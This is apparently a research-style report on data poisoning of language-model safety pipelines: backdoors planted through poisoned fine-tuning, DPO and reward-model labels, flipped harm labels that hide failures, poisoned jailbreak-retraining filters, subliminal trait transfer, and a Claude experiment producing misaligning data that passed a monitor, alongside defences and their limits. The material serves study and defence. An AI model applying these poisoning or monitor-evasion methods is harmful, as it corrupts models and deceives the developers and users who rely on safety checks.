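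The order of the stages also matters. When Sanderson and colleagues placed a clean round of DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, it largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. A backdoor planted during the DPO round was more likely to survive.

In an open project, one person may be able to poison both stages. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and ranked replies, so a single attacker could have contributed data to each stage. Someone checking the two datasets separately might find too little poison in either to cause concern.

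### Share or absolute number?

The 2025 Arena release has 140,000 conversations. If an attack needs 5 per cent of the data, the attacker would have to cast about 7,000 false votes. If it needs only 212 records, the number that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward models, the attacker would have to falsify 0.15 per cent of the release, and that percentage would fall as the collection grew.

The best evidence that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every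 model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the extra clean data made little difference. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result. Souly and colleagues didn't test preference labels, or whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

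Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, took their results as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Training for two passes on data that was 3 per cent poisoned exposed the language model to more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5 per cent, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts, which may teach the model less than new ones would. They also never changed the size of the dataset, so the share and the number of different poisoned records always rose together.

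The worked example suggests how both results could be right. The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on how much honest data contradicts them. Suppose the collection grows from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000, with all the new ones on other subjects. The 60 flips still outweigh the honest labels on the dangerous subject, though they now make up only 0.06 per cent of the total. If honest raters instead add 900 comparisons on the dangerous subject, the attacker needs more than 500 random flips to reverse the result.

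The fine-tuning experiment fits this account. Souly and colleagues added ordinary harmless instructions as clean data, but always kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. The extra data diluted the poison without contradicting it, since honest data can contradict very little when the trigger appears only in poisoned records.

Yang and colleagues' formula gives the opposite result for label flips without a new trigger. The attacker has to cancel a gradient that is summed over the clean comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need to add more in proportion to the size of the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the poisoned share matters for another reason: it determines how often the model encounters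 the trigger.

The preference experiments described here changed the share of poisoned pairs within a dataset of fixed size, so they can't separate the two explanations. An experiment that could would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean pairs, first on unrelated subjects and then on the same subject as the poisoned pairs. Until someone runs that test, a maintainer has no good reason to assume that a larger collection is safer from a backdoor.

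### Rewards that need no raters

Some training needs no preference labels. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score better than the rest. If a rule supplies the scores, for example by checking a mathematical answer against the correct one, there is no label to flip. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments for this reason, although they note that it can still be attacked when untrusted computers generate the answers.

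The protection comes from the rule rather than from GRPO. Duan and colleagues successfully attacked a version of GRPO for image generators that took its scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. In their survey of 14 image generators, every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report had used preference training, often with some form of GRPO.

Checkable rewards also work for only some tasks. A program can run code against a set of tests, but there is no comparable check for whether an answer about household chemicals is helpful safety advice or a recipe for poison gas. A developer could therefore train a model to do mathematics without any raters and still depend on preference labels to teach it when to refuse.

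## What does tampering with red-team data and harm labels achieve?

The effect depends on how people use the data. If they use it to measure how often a model fails, false labels make a dangerous model look safe without changing the model. If they train a safety filter on it, the filter may let through harmful text the attacker chose, or block harmless text. If they train a model to refuse harmful requests, the model can learn to refuse the wrong requests. Researchers have produced large effects in filters and refusal training by poisoning 1 or 2 per cent of the data. Few of them simply flipped harm labels, though, so there is little evidence on that attack.

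### How contests judge their entries

Public contests are a large source of red-team data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated tasks, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Depending on the task, the organisers judged entries with a program that checked whether the model had taken the forbidden action, a vote by three language models on the conversation, or both. Participants whose entries failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to the institute's staff.

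Appeals could correct only wrongly rejected entries, because participants who gained points by mistake had no reason to appeal. In a task that required making a model write French, one participant had it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. In a task that required the model to know it was doing wrong, another persuaded it to sell insulin at ten times the permitted price by telling it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated. Both entries passed the automated judges. The participants probably wanted points and weren't trying to corrupt the data, but each pass created a false record of a model failing. The organisers applied a stricter automated judge before choosing 4,700 attacks for a benchmark.

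A later contest tested whether instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages could hijack a model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most tasks, a program checked the model's action and a language model scored from 0 to 10 how well the reply concealed that action. The organisers chose the pass mark of 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

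IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a contest run by Singapore's digital development agency in which scoring depended less on opinion. More than 80 invited experts tried to extract a hidden piece of text from each system. The text existed in advance and was different for every participant, so they couldn't score by persuading a lenient judge or copying someone else's answer. This method works for leaks, but it can't determine whether a model's medical advice was harmful.

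### Fifty labels out of 1,000

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 80 of 1,000 attack prompts, a failure rate of 8 per cent. If an attacker marks 50 of those answers harmless, the reported rate falls to 3 per cent. Changing 5 per cent of the labels has hidden 62.5 per cent of the failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the false rate runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent, so even a careful reader would wrongly rule out the true rate of 8 per cent.

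Careless errors would have had the opposite effect. If someone flipped 50 of the 1,000 labels at random, about four would hide failures and 46 would turn harmless answers into apparent failures, so the reported rate would rise to about 12.2 per cent. When a share ε of labels is wrong at random:

reported rate = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true rate

Random errors also make models look more alike. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, true failure rates of 8 and 5 per cent are measured as 12.2 and 9.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7. The gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, applies the same factor to the gap between two measures of a single model's safety judgement. It warns that errors that depend on the model's score could widen that gap instead. An attacker can choose which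 errors to make. Hiding 50 of the worse model's failures would lower its measured rate from 8 per cent to 3 and make it look safer than the better model.

A developer could also dismiss failures openly by disputing the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by the makers of a safety filter, re-examined prompts that benchmarks had labelled harmful but the filter had passed as safe, and concluded that 77 per cent of those labels were wrong. The makers were judging their own product, but they may well be right, since their examples include harmless paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration, and they published scores both with and without the corrections. If a maker can credibly reject 77 per cent of its filter's apparent misses, an attacker could hide 62.5 per cent of a model's failures without the result looking obviously implausible.

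### Correct records in a misleading collection

An attacker can lower the same failure rate without writing any false labels, either by omitting prompts or by flooding the collection with easy ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts concern one dangerous subject, and the model fails on 40 of these and on 40 of the other 900. Omitting 90 of the dangerous prompts, chosen at random, leaves about 44 failures in 910 prompts, or 4.8 per cent. If the attacker keeps every prompt and adds 1,000 easy ones that the model always handles safely, the rate falls to 80 in 2,000, or 4 per cent.

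Reporting a separate rate for each subject defeats the flooding, because the failure rate on dangerous prompts is still 40 per cent. It helps less against omission, which can leave too few prompts for a precise estimate. Four failures in ten prompts is also 40 per cent, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

Participants in a red-teaming contest can lower a model's measured failure rate by submitting many attacks that they expect to fail. Dziemian and colleagues calculated this rate by dividing successful attacks by all attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5 per cent over about 12,000 attempts, so another 12,000 failed attempts would have halved it. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept reworded versions of the same strategy because they saw no clear way to remove them. They also hid the models' names and shuffled them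 for each participant, which would make it harder to target a particular company's model.

Withholding an attack could matter more than adding useless ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant had contributed the contest's most widely applicable group of attacks. It contained 63 near-identical entries that worked in 21 tasks and against nine models. If that person had withheld them, the organisers might never have learned of the weakness. The $40,000 in prize money gave participants a reason to report their attacks, but a criminal or a rival government might value a working attack more highly.

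The choice of attacks also affects which models look safe. None of the benchmark attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. A collection of genuine attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. The organisers' public release has this limitation because, to prevent misuse, they published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen and none of which worked on any closed model.

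### What poisoned data does to a filter

The most direct experiment on a safety filter is by Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*. They studied a method that retrains a filter whenever somebody finds a jailbreak that gets past it. A language model writes variants of the new jailbreak, and the filter learns to recognise them. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in some of the submitted jailbreaks to make the language model write text of the attacker's choosing. They needed only 18 submissions to poison 1 per cent of a training set of 6,000 examples this way.

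One version of the attack made the filter block harmless text. The filter wrongly flagged 98 per cent of questions about professional law, while false alarms on subjects the attacker hadn't targeted averaged 4.7 per cent across the five subjects tested. Such a filter would be useless to lawyers, but its developer might not notice unless somebody tested it on legal questions.

The second version made the filter miss harmful requests. The planted examples resembled ordinary requests but conspicuously left out one subject, and the filter learned to treat that subject as a sign of safety. The poisoned filter missed 87 per cent of harmful requests that mentioned Harry Potter, while a filter trained on clean data missed 6 per cent. With another subject, the poisoned filter missed 96 per cent.

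The system automatically marked everything derived from a jailbreak as unsafe, so harmless text entered the training set labeled as harmful without the attackers changing any labels. Because these labels were false, the attack differs from ordinary omission, in which every record is true.

In a simpler version of the attack, more relevant to an open dataset, the researchers put the poisoned examples straight into the training data at the same 1 per cent rate, as a contributor might. The filter missed 62 to 63 per cent of general harmful requests and 94 to 100 per cent of jailbreaks when the chosen subject was present. Replacing the model that wrote the variants with one trained to ignore hidden instructions cut the false alarms on legal questions from 98 per cent to zero, but that change would not stop someone who can add records directly.

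Plain label flips have received less attention. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a model trained to call harmful prompts safe when they contain a trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly weakened a spam filter. Nobody appears to have published a test that flips labels on one harmful subject in a public safety dataset, without a trigger, and measures how many flips it takes to weaken a modern filter.

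The closest figures come from a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5 per cent of the training labels, made the classifier mistake 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars. Trucks made up about 3 per cent of the data, so the attack relabelled only about a sixth of them, which is surprisingly few for so large an effect. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent, which is also odd because misclassifying nearly all the trucks could have lowered it by up to 2.9 points. The experiment needs to be repeated on text before anyone relies on the figure of 48 labels.

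For any classifier, if a class makes up 1 per cent of the test data, failing on that whole class lowers overall accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. A filter could therefore miss every request about a rare but catastrophic kind of harm and still score well.

Leaving a subject out of a filter's training data seems to do less damage than poisoning the data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a filter trained without any examples of four kinds of risk. It recognised three of them about as well as a filter trained on everything, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2 per cent. The filter had apparently learned some general signs of harm from the other subjects. An attacker who relied on omission would have to find a subject that doesn't share those signs.

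### Teaching a model to refuse the wrong things

Poisoned data can also teach models to refuse harmless requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models on 10,000 examples, some of which were refusals of harmless requests about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of a political party. When 2 per cent of the examples were false refusals, Llama 2 7B refused 68 per cent of harmless requests about the chosen groups. At 12 per cent, it refused about 90 per cent, while its refusal rate on unrelated subjects stayed around 2 per cent.

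These attackers had more control than most contributors to an open collection would. They also added matching requests about other groups, paired with helpful answers, so that the model learned which group to refuse requests about, and they trained for 100 passes through the data. Two hundred false refusals added to someone else's dataset might have less effect.

A poisoned dataset can improve the score a developer relies on when choosing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports an experiment with FalseReject, a public dataset for reducing unnecessary refusals. The researchers changed 2 per cent of its training examples so that the model refused harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. They then tested two small models on the untouched benchmark. The models scored 36 and 37 points higher for answering harmless requests than versions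 trained on ordinary data, but they refused about 92 and almost 100 per cent of new requests on the two poisoned subjects.

The researchers ran each test only once. Their DPO runs tried to plant hostility to AI rather than refusals and succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time, so supervised training on example answers may be the easier route for an attacker.

Leaving out examples may matter more in refusal training than in filters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to 29.7 per cent of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 16.5 per cent in better-covered categories. This is a correlation, and the rare categories may simply be harder. A different training schedule reduced the rates to 7.5 and 4.4 per cent, so a developer can compensate for much of the damage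 without knowing whether the omission was deliberate.

### Disagreement as cover

It is hard to prove that a harm label is false because honest raters often disagree about harm. When people relabelled prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they kept 72.5 per cent of the original labels, changed 15.2 per cent from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3 per cent from harmful to safe. They changed more labels from safe to harmful among adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose and make up much of any red-team collection.

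Choosing a different rater can change a failure rate as much as the attack in the worked example. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 of 1,050 exchanges harmful and another marked 103. Their labels would give failure rates of 15.3 and 9.8 per cent. That difference of 5.5 points is slightly larger than the five-point change the attacker made by hiding 50 failures.

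Raters sometimes disagree because they are judging different things. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that a label in the public dataset BeaverTails covers the request and the answer together, so a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal counts as safe. Someone who copied that label onto the request alone would wrongly mark the request as safe. An attacker could do this deliberately and call it a conversion error.

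Even with these rules written down, BeaverTails' raters agreed on whether an item was safe only 81.68 per cent of the time. Suppose a second rater disputes 180 of 1,000 honest labels, spread evenly through the set, and an attacker then flips 50 of the 1,000. On average, nine of the flipped labels now match the second rater's judgement and the other 41 now conflict with it. Disputed labels rise from 180 to 212, and agreement falls from 82 to about 79 per cent, a drop few maintainers would find suspicious.

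Checking only the answers marked unsafe is more informative, but honest judges disagree on those too. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used two automated judges to rate 400 answers, and they agreed on 90.25 per cent. Of the 62 answers the first judge rated unsafe, however, the second rated 26 (42 per cent) safe. An attacker who marked a similar share of unsafe answers as harmless could cite that result in defence, but only for borderline answers, since no honest rater would mark working instructions for a nerve agent as harmless.

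## Can poisoned annotations be found and removed before training?

Developers can find and remove only some poisoned annotations. They can train in a way that limits how much any one record matters, or they can inspect the records and discard suspicious ones. Both approaches have some success against random errors and low-quality data, but targeted label flips are much harder to counter. In one experiment, the method that worked best against random flips did far more harm than good when the flips were targeted. Some poisoned records also look harmless individually and have little effect until a developer mixes them with clean data.

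### Correcting for an assumed error rate

The simplest methods assume that a share ε of the labels is wrong and that the errors are random. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss on a record, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and let L′ be the loss on the same record with its label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) combine the two differently:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

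rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO makes the model less confident in every label. rDPO subtracts the average effect of random flips, which works if the developer knows ε. Neither method tries to identify the false labels.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested both methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They flipped 10, 20 or 30 per cent of 19,852 preference labels at random and gave both methods the true flip rate. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. In the table, 50 per cent means the two models' answers were equally good. The last two methods treat each record separately.

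| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss, while cDPO did worse than no correction.

Correcting for a single error rate does little against an attack on one subject. In the earlier example, 60 flips among 10,000 labels cut the safe answer's share of the votes on a dangerous subject from 90 to 42 per cent. If that subject had its own score, rDPO would change a share p to (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With the true overall error rate of 0.6 per cent, the safe answer's share would move from 42 to 41.9 per cent. If a cautious developer assumed an error rate of 30 per cent instead, the share would fall to 30 per cent, because the correction strengthens whichever answer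 has the majority, which on this subject is the attacker's.

### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai turned their formula for the effect of a single flip into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They give each pair of answers an impact score:

score = β × ‖Δψ‖

Here ‖Δψ‖ is the size of the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping a vote reverses the difference but not its size, so a vote can't alter the score. The Trim-K method deletes the K pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them at reduced weight. In the main experiment, the weights ranged from about 9 per cent for the top pair to almost full weight for the last of the K.

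The developer must set K to at least the number of flips. The researchers prove a limit on how far any set of up to K flips can push the training gradient from its clean value. After trimming, the flips contribute at most K × s/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs and s is the highest remaining score. The full limit also includes the error from deleting honest pairs. This limit doesn't guarantee a better result than ordinary DPO.

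They tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, flipping 30 per cent of the labels in each attack as a deliberately severe test. They trained a simple model on fixed numerical representations of the text instead of fine-tuning a language model. The table shows how far its choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

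| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

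The targeted attack used flips that together pushed the model in the opposite direction from honest training. rDPO, the best method against random flips, was the worst in the table against the targeted ones. Trim-K also did worse than no defence, because the 48,000 pairs it deleted included only 42 per cent of the targeted flips. About 27,800 of the deleted pairs were honest, and the same number of false pairs stayed in, making up a quarter of the remaining data.

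The penalty helped against the targeted attack because it stopped the model from moving far in any direction, including the right one. WDPO, a method designed for cases where training data differs from later use, works similarly here. It gave the best result against targeted flips but was almost as far from clean DPO when there was no attack.

At lower poisoning rates, the defence can do more harm than good. In a smaller experiment on three datasets, the researchers repeated the targeted attack at rates from 5 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent on Anthropic's data, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance from 0.120 to 0.071. At 5 per cent it increased the distance from 0.015 to 0.039, and the other two datasets showed the same pattern. The attacks that Rando and Tramèr tested poisoned 0.5 to 10 per cent of the data, so a defence tuned for 30 per cent could do more damage than the attack.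 Ordinary DPO did well against the low-rate attacks in this experiment partly because those attacks came less close to their target. None of these tests of the defence included a trigger.

### Weighting each record by its reliability

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives every record a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, the method treats the chance of seeing that label as:

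wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A record with w = 1 counts as it would in ordinary DPO. A record with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as if its label were reversed. Training begins with ordinary DPO on all the labels. Records keep a weight of exactly 1 if the resulting model's predictions match their labels or contradict them only mildly. The method reduces the weight of strongly contradicted records, retrains the model and repeats the process.

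The developer doesn't have to know how many labels are false, but most labels must be reliable, and the first DPO model's preferences must already be roughly correct. Luo and colleagues note that flipping a minority of labels can break the second condition if the flips depend on the content of the records. The flips in a targeted attack on one subject depend on content in this way.

In the language-model experiments, the win rate didn't fall even when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. But the flips were random, and the method found few of them. It reduced the weight of 30 to 31 per cent of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13 per cent of the honest ones. If the same rates held for an attacker who flipped 100 of 20,000 labels, the method would reduce the weight of about 30 false labels and 2,400 honest ones.

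PLC-DPO did equally well without concentrating its corrections on the false labels. It partly reverses every label, and only about 10, 20 and 30 per cent of its total correction fell on flipped pairs at the three flip rates, as expected by chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the poisoned labels, since it may come mostly from treating every label as slightly less reliable during training.

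In simulations with known true preferences, RW-DPO flagged 95 per cent of flipped labels and less than 1 per cent of honest ones when the flips affected only clear-cut comparisons, where at least 97 per cent of honest raters would agree. It barely corrected the direction the model had learned when flips depended instead on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The average error in direction fell from 0.591 with ordinary DPO to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a model given the correct labels.

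Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detection from a single label. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped, and that the detector knows exactly how honest raters would vote. If honest raters would split 70 to 30, the best possible detector is wrong 30 per cent of the time. As with harm labels, an attacker's changes are hardest to detect in disputed cases.

### Comparing records with a trusted model

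RW-DPO evaluates labels using a model trained on those same labels. A developer can reduce this circularity by training a separate model on a small vetted set, then having people review every new label that differs from that model's prediction. The vetted set has to cover the subject under attack, or the model's predictions on that subject will be unreliable. Even then, checking labels one by one can't reveal a backdoor if the poisoned records carry believable preferences.

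An influence estimate measures how much a training record contributed to a particular output. One method compares gradients. If a record and a harmful answer push the model's parameters in similar directions, the record may have helped cause the answer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines this idea for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. It compares the gradients of insecure-code training examples with those of the harmful answers the trained models later gave.

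Influence estimates require a trial training run and a harmful answer to trace. Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has no such answer. The estimates are therefore better suited to finding the records that caused a known failure than to screening a dataset before training.

### Inspecting a reward model's features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside the reward model instead. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's internal activity. To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activity on preferred answers (h⁺) with its activity on rejected ones (h⁻):

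s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read examples of the features with the largest positive or negative s and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same score more than 80 per cent of the time.

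They used these features to score every preference pair. For each answer, they subtracted the activity of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and divided by the answer's length. The pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If a preferred answer scores 0.25 and a rejected one −0.30, the pair scores 0.55. Flipping the label changes this to −0.55, so clear-cut safety pairs with flipped labels should rank at the bottom, where a developer can review or delete them.

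The ranking does pick out influential pairs. When Shi and colleagues flipped the top 5 per cent, the smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while flipping a random 5 per cent had almost no effect. Deleting pairs from the bottom gave much smaller changes:

| Pairs deleted | Smaller model's safety score | Larger model's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 93.1 | 95.4 |
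| 4% | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 95.8 |

Using the reward model's own scores to choose which pairs to delete left the smaller model between 92.2 and 93.0, so the features helped. But the researchers had planted no false labels in the data they cleaned, so the experiment shows that the method can remove some unhelpful records without testing whether it can find an attacker's. An attacker could also choose pairs whose answers barely activate the 32 features, and those pairs would stay near the middle of the ranking whichever answer was labeled as better.

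The method would become circular if a developer used public feature labels instead of GPT-4o's ratings. An attacker could get a few safety features excluded by giving them harmless labels, and the pairs those features would have exposed would then look ordinary. Because the method uses only 32 features, a few false labels could have a large effect. Shi and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o read activating examples. Their method is still circular, though less so, because they chose the features using the same preference labels that they later inspected. A clean reference dataset would avoid that too.

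### Harmful data that passes screening

Content screening depends on harmful records looking harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this assumption at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts.

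They describe the test as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. An outsider poisoning a public dataset would rarely have unlimited access to a company's private monitor. An open project that publishes its screening program gives every contributor that access, but also lets honest people find the program's mistakes.

Subliminal learning is even harder to screen for, because the records may contain nothing relevant. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, wrote unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that data acquired the trait. This happened only when both models had started from the same original model. A contributor who submitted answers written by a biased copy of a popular open model might therefore pass the bias to other models trained from that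 open model, but not to every model trained on the dataset.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has found content filtering unreliable against this kind of transfer. It also cites an experiment in which replacing a quarter of the data with lists from an unbiased model almost stopped the transfer, but the paper's own results show that diluting the data can instead strengthen it.

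### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only correctly formatted lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for nobody. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

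Longer training did not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and removing the names from all the data also ended the effect. In another test, the dataset stayed at 30,000 lists while the poisoned share varied. German answers to Michael peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

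The explanation they propose is that the poisoned records always combine the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the trigger (Michael's name). Training can link German to either, and the task is the easier link. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the trait stays hidden. The clean records show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simplified model gives the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

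L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone produce 3 per cent of the trait. Adding 100,000 clean records of the same kind raises this to 76 per cent.

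The effect also appeared without subliminal learning when Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test of its work, paired with an instruction that encouraged it. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions. The rate was 15.7 per cent when only 20 per cent of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. Without the instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

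A maintainer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong and add the batch to the main collection, which already contains matching clean records from honest contributors. A better test would be to mix the batch with similar clean data before training, then try the trained model with each name, phrase or template that appears only in the batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

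The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, with data the researchers constructed themselves. None of the experiments used preference labels. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait only when there were about 500 poisoned ones.

### The cost to honest minorities

Every method that flags unusual labels also flags honest raters who disagree with the majority. Suppose 90 of 100 honest raters prefer one answer and ten prefer the other. If a filter deletes the ten as probable errors, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the reward model learns to be more certain than the raters were as a group. If the ten were the only raters who knew the subject, the filter has also removed the best evidence. Shi and colleagues similarly say that deleting more than 4 per cent of pairs stopped helping because heavier removal discards rare borderline cases that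 the reward model learns from.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) presents a training method for cases where a model's users differ from the people who supplied its preference data. The method treats label errors and differences of opinion within a group as the same kind of uncertainty. It gives more weight to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst, up to a limit. If a group supplied 10 per cent of the data and the limit allows a tenth of the total weight to move, that group's weight can rise to 20 per cent.

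This protects a real minority, but it could also double the influence of an attacker whose accounts looked like one. Trimming and reliability weighting could instead discount a real minority. The preference records alone may not show whether a small group that keeps disagreeing on one subject is a community with its own view or one person with many accounts.

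## How do wikis contain vandalism, and which of their defences carry over?

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on programs and volunteers to undo the bad ones. They remove much of the obvious vandalism within minutes, but plausible falsehoods on pages that few people read can last for years. A feature label is more like one of those pages than a popular article. A label collection could copy Wikipedia's page histories, easy reversal and delayed release of data, but automatic tests would have to do much of the checking that readers do on Wikipedia.

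### Filters and bots

Suppose one person replaces a politician's Wikipedia article with insults, and another changes the opening date of a rural railway station from 1887 to 1878. Both edits face the same defences, which *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* sorts by speed. It is posted on Phabricator, the public task tracker of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

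Filters check an edit before publication against fixed rules, including lists of forbidden links and page titles. When a filter blocks an edit, the editor sees a notice and can report a mistake, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes from the Free University of Berlin. A filter could stop insults, but no sensible rule would stop an editor from changing one year to another.

Bots then revert some published edits, often within seconds. The best known is ClueBot NG, which volunteers run on English Wikipedia. According to figures posted in reply to *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023), it made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day until early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day between September 2022 and June 2023. Its maintainer said that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever retrained the model or changed its thresholds. Reverts may have fallen because edits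 improved or other defences caught more vandalism, but the bot was also short of computing power, and part of it had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days.

By June 2023, people were undoing about 8 per cent of ClueBot NG's reverts, down from about 16 per cent at the start. Not all of the undone reverts were mistakes, since vandals can undo reverts too. According to logs, the bot made 155 successful reverts on one day and 118 on the next. Over those two days, it also apparently left 25 edits alone because the editors had already made enough edits. An attacker could get the same exemption by doing some honest work first.

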